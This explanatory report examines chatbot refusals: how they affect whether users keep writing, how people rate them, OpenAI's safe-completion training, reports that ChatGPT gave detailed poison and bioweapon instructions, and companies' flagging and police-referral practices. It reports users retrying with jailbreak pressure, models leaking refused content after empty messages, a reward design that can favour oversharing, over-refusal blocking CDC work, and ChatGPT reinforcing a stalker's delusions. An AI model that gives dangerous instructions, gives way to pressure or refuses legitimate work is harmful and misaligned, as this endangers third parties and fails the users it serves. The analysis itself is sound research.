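| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | about 15% |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | about 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | about 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WildChat risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | about 2% |
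| Llama-13b, LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | about 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | about 24% |

The first seven rows show significant losses. In the other six, the interval includes zero.

Of every 100 people whom the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused, about 66 would have stopped even if it had answered, another 17 stopped because of the refusal, and 17 wrote again. The refusal therefore halved the number who continued, but most of those who stopped would have done so anyway.

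The baselines also affect how to read the small estimates. When GPT-4.1-mini answered prompts like the ones it refused, hardly anyone continued, so a refusal could lower the continuation rate by at most about 2 points, and the near-zero result doesn't mean that its users tolerated refusals well. Similarly, GPT-4o's refusals lowered the rate by 2.6 times as many points on general traffic as on the risky sample, a gap Kireyev attributes to the different users. As a share of those who would have continued, the losses were closer, at 42% and 29%.

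Across the three GPT-4 versions, the loss seems to shrink with each release, from 17 to 13 to 10 points, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The selection rule allowed intervals up to 12 points wide, calculated as if every conversation were independent. After Kireyev accounted for repeated conversations by the same user, four of the 13 combinations had intervals wider than 12 points.

### Why refusals seemed to keep GPT-3.5 users writing

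Taken at face value, the first estimate means that a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo made users 8 points more likely to write again. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users. When only conversations from different addresses were paired, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

Kireyev also had a language model classify the messages that followed refusals. For GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages repeated the refused request or tried to force the model to comply. The share was also 78% for all 13 combinations together, so it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 was different.

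The empty messages are a better explanation. They made up 41% of what GPT-3.5 users sent after a refusal, and no more than 5.5% in any other combination. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in Kireyev's spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. In a rough calculation that counts only messages with text, about 19% of users continued after a refusal, compared with 24% after an answer, so the gain of 8 points becomes a loss of about 5.

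### Could something else explain the losses?

The method assumes that, among prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance of leaving. A hostile tone could break this assumption if it affects whether the chatbot refuses, the 1,024 numbers don't capture it, and hostile users leave sooner anyway. Visitors to the LMSYS site could also change the temperature setting, which the log did not record.

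Kireyev tested some of the alternative explanations. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate tripled between November 2023 and March 2024, so a change in its users over those months could have distorted the result. Also adjusting for the date changed the estimates for the largest logs by at most 0.13 points.

Kireyev uses a sensitivity analysis developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to test whether unrecorded factors could explain the results. If only chance mattered, the two conversations in a matched pair would have the same odds of a refusal. A hidden factor could multiply one conversation's odds by Γ (gamma), and the analysis measures how large Γ must be before that factor could explain the result. Kireyev counts a value of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 combinations reach it.

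That is only limited reassurance, because two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, show no clear effect in the main estimates. They pass when the pairs match on risk score alone, a method that paired a request for code to "destroy world" with a medical exam question. Kireyev says this kind of matching exaggerates losses. Of the seven significant losses, the paper names only three that pass when the pairs also match on content: the March 2023 GPT-4, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o on general traffic. These three deserve the most confidence and Vicuna-13b the least, because its loss fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant when a different model labelled the refusals.

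The method also cannot measure the effect of refusing requests that a chatbot always refuses, because it needs similar prompts that the chatbot answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few of these for a precise estimate. The results therefore mostly describe borderline requests, such as the *Encanto* story, not ones that chatbots refuse consistently.

### What does leaving mean?

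This study counts everyone who leaves after a refusal the same way, whether they are an attacker giving up, a tester who has seen what they wanted to see, or a nurse whose harmless question was refused. A company would want the attacker to leave and the nurse to stay, and would probably not mind whether the tester left. A loss of 17 points could therefore be a success or a failure, depending on how many of each there were.

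Someone who opens a new conversation and sends the same prompt again also counts as having left. This could be common, since 93% of conversations in the largest log came from addresses that appeared more than once. Kireyev says the method measures only what happens within a conversation, not whether people stop using the product.

Others may take the request to a different chatbot. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) modelled people's choices between pairs of chatbots and found that companies' proprietary models gave better answers but refused more. Those refusals helped weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If a refusal sends an attacker to one of those models, the company loses a user and may not prevent any harm.

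Staying after a refusal is as ambiguous as leaving, because most of the people who kept writing still wanted what the chatbot had refused. Of the messages with text sent after a refusal in the 13 combinations, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics or other pressure. Only 10% moved to a new topic, and 8% complained without trying again. After an answer, 6.5% used jailbreak tactics and 1% complained.

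Kireyev concludes that the measured losses understate how much refusals reduce satisfied use. That is plausible for people who wanted a longer conversation, but someone who gets a complete answer may also leave satisfied. The teacher in the Singapore study who thought pranksters soon got bored may have been right, but these results can't confirm it because nobody knows which of the people who left were pranksters.

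### How people judge refusals

Votes give more direct evidence of what people like. On Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 such comparisons in which the user sent a single prompt. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain hacking, from technical ones, such as replying that the model has no access to current prices.

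Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won only 4%. The penalty was smaller for clearly sensitive prompts and for longer refusals that addressed what the user had asked. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38%, so voters did not seem to mind a warning if they also got an answer.

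The two kinds of refusal followed different prompts, so the gap between 8% and 16% may partly reflect what people asked for. The gap also doesn't show that people dislike moral language, because Pasch counted a bare "I cannot help" as an ethical refusal if safety was the reason. And voters could see the other model's reply, which makes a refusal look worse than it would in an ordinary chat. Someone testing which chatbot would answer a harmful request would vote for the one that did.

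In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 American participants read a neutral question and a reason for asking it. For example, the question might be how to make fire without matches, and the reason might be a camping trip or a possible need to destroy evidence of a crime. They then rated one of five types of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to something safer, partial compliance or a full answer. Across 3,840 ratings, full answers did best even when the reason was malicious. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

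The assigned reason had almost no effect by itself, but people playing someone malicious reacted worse to refusals than people playing someone harmless. All of them were acting, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. Real criminals or boundary testers may react differently.

Partial compliance in this experiment was also slightly deceptive, because the replies were deliberately vague and didn't state that anything had been left out. Participants may have liked them partly because they didn't notice a refusal. A worried parent who got such a reply could think they had the whole answer. Being open about a refusal can make people like the reply less, though, since participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated even explained refusals below false answers.

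The wording of refusals has changed since most of these conversations took place. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but models from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. They suspect that moralising refusals can shame or provoke users, but did not test this on people. Kireyev's results for refusals from 2023 to 2025 may therefore not hold for current ones.

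### Training a chatbot to answer the safe part

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write safe completions. This training focuses on whether the reply would be dangerous, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to judge mainly whether the request looked malicious. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

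In the first stage, a model receives the prompt and OpenAI's written policy, reasons about the policy and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, or a refusal that suggests an alternative. Another model removes the unsafe examples. The model in training then gets the remaining examples without the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory.

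In the second stage, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers something useful instead. As an example with invented scores, suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. Detailed instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's policy allows, might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the reward were the average of the two scores instead, the detailed instructions would still get 0.5.

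Multiplying the scores can still reward a model for saying too much. A more detailed reply that slightly breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward of 0.72 would be higher than the safe overview's, so training would favour the more detailed reply. How often this happens depends on how heavily the safety score penalises minor violations.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared o3 with GPT-5 and trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also more capable, so the smaller pair is a better test of the method. In that pair, the method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on the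 others.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the smaller pair of models, they rated 90% of replies from the model with the new training as safe, compared with 87% from the one trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The new training also cut by a third the share of replies they considered clearly unsafe.

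In the automated tests, however, the smaller model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, because unsafe replies were generally less severe after the new training. But people who really intend harm may be more common in this category. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is also less impressive because the automated scale gave a flat refusal the lowest possible score, so any safe reply with some relevant advice would score higher.

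The results also cover only single replies, so they do not show what a persistent user could assemble from many replies, as GAO's investigators did. A system that gives general information more readily could make this easier, unless it also evaluates the whole conversation.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a way to adjust a model while it is running so that it still refuses clearly but also explains why and offers a safer alternative. Unlike the vague replies in *Let Them Down Easy!*, these refusals make it plain to users that the chatbot has withheld something.

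Nobody has yet shown whether safe completions keep people in a conversation or reduce retries. Kireyev's method would be poorly suited to testing this because it labels every reply as either a refusal or not, and a safe completion is partly both. The problem already appears with GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, where a second labelling model classified 82% of the supposed refusals as compliant. To study safe completions, researchers would have to treat partial answers as a separate category and record whether users got what they needed.

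## Questions about poisons and biological weapons put to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received detailed instructions. The questions began in the summer of 2025, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities.

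Unlike researchers reading WildChat, OpenAI could look up what else each of these people had typed, but it still had to guess which of them were dangerous.

### What the Journal reported

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises the Journal's article for the technology site Gizmodo. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The Journal did not fully explain how the conversations came to light, but Pearl takes them to be real use rather than tests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release.

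OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. A poison usually threatens a few people, whereas a contagious disease could kill a great many. People also have more everyday reasons to ask about poisons, such as writing a murder mystery or helping a child who has swallowed something.

According to the Journal's sources, ChatGPT gave some of the instructions "patiently" and at a level a high school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to unnamed people familiar with the review. Accurate instructions do not by themselves make a reader able to carry out the work. GNET notes that after a separate New York Times investigation of similar answers, experts cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

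OpenAI replied that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It said it tells the police when it considers a threat credible. It reported none of these users, presumably because it considered none of them a credible threat.

At least one conversation casts doubt on that judgement. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the Journal's article, describes a user who asked for a deadly poison, got thorough instructions and then said they wanted to kill their parents. The user could have been joking, but anyone reading the conversation would have had to take the remark seriously.

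### What later coverage added

Some later reports went further than the Journal's evidence, at least as Pearl describes it. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) called the answers "workable", although nobody is reported to have tried them, and attributed a surge in such questions to an upgrade to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to publish a count from before the upgrade to show a surge, and even then a rise could mean that staff had started looking harder.

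Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its own safety framework. The company worried that a model could soon help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, widened the story from ChatGPT to "AI chatbots". Sources also disagree about when users asked the questions. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reports hundreds of users "since last summer", which could mean a whole year.

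The best-supported parts of the story are that OpenAI knew of hundreds of such users, that most of them asked about poisons, and that OpenAI banned them without telling the police. That figure includes only the users OpenAI noticed. We don't know how many of them got a usable answer, why they asked, or whether any of them acted on what they were told.

The Journal also reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Digi.no reports such a problem at the CDC, the US public health agency, where staff had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because it refused questions containing the word "pathogen". Critics may still see OpenAI's approach as putting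 growth before safety.

### What a company can see

A company holds a user's earlier conversations, so it can see whether someone asked about poison once or repeatedly, and what they did after a refusal. It can also link accounts through sign-up details and internet connections, while outside researchers can link them only roughly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus, and investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where its traffic came from. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, from which Anthropic worked out the plan of a whole research programme. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes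 a similar investigation, which began with AI-written social media posts and uncovered a much broader propaganda operation.

These records have gaps. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history did not come from one person. Some business customers have an arrangement that Anthropic keeps no copies of their conversations. People Anthropic banned sometimes returned within days under new identities.

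A user's long history may also leave their motive unclear. Anthropic says the people in its five biology cases were working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Much of the same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

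Anthropic adds that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, because skilled ones hide their purpose. Someone who asks for poison and mentions killing their parents is therefore much easier to find than a trained scientist with a cover story. The five cases do not represent typical biology questions, since Anthropic selected its most notable ones. They also provide little evidence about the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT, because they involve specialists who evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions.

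### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems first scan what users type and do. These systems include classifiers, lists of blocked terms, models that reason about a conversation, and tools that match files against known harmful ones.

Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for closer study. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

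Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, rating the overall risk against set criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. In July, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke its rules on violence. OpenAI could therefore notify the parents of a 15-year-old who keeps asking about bombs to amuse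 friends.

The police can also ask the company for user data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses this data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many conversations the referrals came from, how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is being cautious or excessive in making referrals.

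Bans are far more common than police reports. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of every kind in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The share of all bans that were mistaken can't be worked out from this figure, because most banned users never appealed. Some people banned by mistake may not have bothered to appeal, and the operators of fake accounts could open new ones instead.

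Anthropic has also contacted the police about users. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such reports within six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for making them.

### A flagged user who later killed eight people

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account.

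OpenAI employees apparently disagreed about the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account based on the Journal's reporting, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI did not discover her second account until after the police named her, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. The company then gave the account to the police. It also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

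The ban closed one account but did not keep her off ChatGPT. It may have made her harder to watch, since OpenAI did not connect the new account with the one its staff had reviewed. A ban can work well against a troll who loses interest, but it does little to stop someone planning violence.

OpenAI later said that its revised rules would have sent her messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). That is plausible, but the company changed the rules knowing how this case had ended. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts from June 2025 the new rules would have sent to the police, and how many of those users hurt anyone. It is also unknown whether the police would have found grounds to act eight months before the shooting. A court may examine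 these questions, because families of victims have sued OpenAI, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

Warnings can also come from outside a conversation. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit by a San Francisco woman who says OpenAI ignored her pleas for help about a former partner. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and that his harassment escalated to threats of violence. If her account is right, OpenAI had information about him that a classifier could not have found in his messages.

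### Why most flags are wrong

A reviewer in June 2025 saw Van Rootselaar's account among many others. It looks like an obvious warning now because we know what she did. A calculation with invented figures shows how hard it is to pick out the accounts that are real warnings.

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot a question about weapons, and 100 of them intend harm. A rule flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. Only 90 of the 5,085 people flagged, or 1.8%, intend harm.

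Most of the rule's flags would be wrong, even though it catches nine in ten dangerous people and clears 95% of the harmless ones. There are 999 harmless people for every dangerous one, so the 5% of harmless people it flags far outnumber the dangerous people. For half of the flags to be right, the rule could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 harmless people, or 0.09%. If only 10 of the 100,000 people intended harm, the original rule's flags would be right 0.2% of the time.

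An account's history can improve these odds. Each new piece of evidence changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of dangerous people who fit the evidence / share of harmless people who fit it)

The odds that a person is dangerous start at 1 to 999. The first flag multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Suppose the company then looks for repeated, specific questions, and finds them in the histories of 60 of the 90 dangerous people it flagged but only 2% of the harmless ones. This multiplies the odds by about another 33, and the share of correct flags rises to 37.5%.

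| Rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapons question | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Also repeated, specific questions (2% of harmless flagged users have them) | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 40 |
| Also repeated, specific questions (20% of harmless flagged users have them) | 60 | 999 | 5.7% | 40 |

The last row shows how much the value of repetition as evidence depends on the behaviour of harmless users. Hobbyists asking for fun and writers reworking a scene also repeat themselves, and if many harmless users do so, a company can learn very little from repetition. Questions about where to buy materials or when a particular person will be at home are probably better evidence.

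The stricter rule also misses 40 dangerous people instead of 10. Some may have asked only once, and others may have spread their questions across several accounts.

Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Having someone read 5,085 conversations is intrusive but feasible, and most of the people flagged would never notice. Sending 5,085 names to the police would put 4,995 harmless people under suspicion.

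### Should companies report users to the police?

The argument for reporting such users is that a single attacker can do a lot of harm. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and a successful biological attack could kill many more. No US law currently requires companies to report these users, but according to Digi.no, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in May 2026 that would make them report evidence of dangerous threats. OpenAI says its referrals are already helping to disrupt violent plots.

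One of the two news reports it cites for this, as Rijo recounts, is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. OpenAI's report may have saved the boy's life or led to an innocent man's detention.

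Opponents of reporting worry about such errors. In Futurism, Al-Sibai describes fears that armed police could arrive during someone's mental health crisis and that pranksters could use hoax threats to get others into trouble. Trolls have already faked distress to Microsoft's Zo to get the emergency services sent out. Once an AI system is known to be able to inform the police, governments will demand that it do so more often, according to an essay published by O'Reilly.

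Supporters answer that trained people review the cases first and that the threshold is high. The companies already scan these conversations, so much of the privacy loss occurs whether or not anyone calls the police. They can also choose how much to hand over. Withholding a conversation protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the police to recognise a joke or a mistake. The Brazilian man's lawyer complains that investigators received his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told police about a user who said he had bought a rifle and had its chief executive "in his sights", but gave them no transcripts.

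Opponents of reporting reply to the argument from catastrophe that reporting may not prevent one. A careful attacker can hide their purpose or, as Pearl notes of the technology in general, use an openly downloadable model whose refusals someone has removed. But many killers are not careful, and the user who spoke of killing their parents did not hide it. Reporting could stop some such people even if it never caught a skilled bioterrorist.

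The two sides could accept the same error rate and still disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person intends an attack, *r* the chance that a report would prevent it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a false report. Reporting does more good than harm if

p × r × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false report. If a report always prevented the attack, it would be worth reporting anyone with at least a 0.1% chance of intending one, and the flags in the first row of the table would easily qualify. If reports worked only 5% of the time, that chance would have to be about 2%, and the same flags would fall just short. Reporting everyone could also make reports less effective, because the police would have thousands of harmless people to investigate.

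The calculation leaves out people who stop confiding in chatbots because they fear being reported. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because it feels private, but may tell nobody if they expect a visit from the police. A teacher in Singapore similarly thought pupils asked their chatbot about things they would not raise with an adult. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in 2025 for people at risk of hurting themselves. It did not refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Those who favour reporting can reply that a threat to somebody else is different, because the person at risk has no say in whether it stays private. Nobody has measured how many people stop talking, or how many of them a chatbot would have helped.

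OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could supply some of the missing figures. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. To estimate *p* and *r*, outsiders would need to know what happened after each referral, including how many of the people reported were joking, writing fiction or testing the chatbot.
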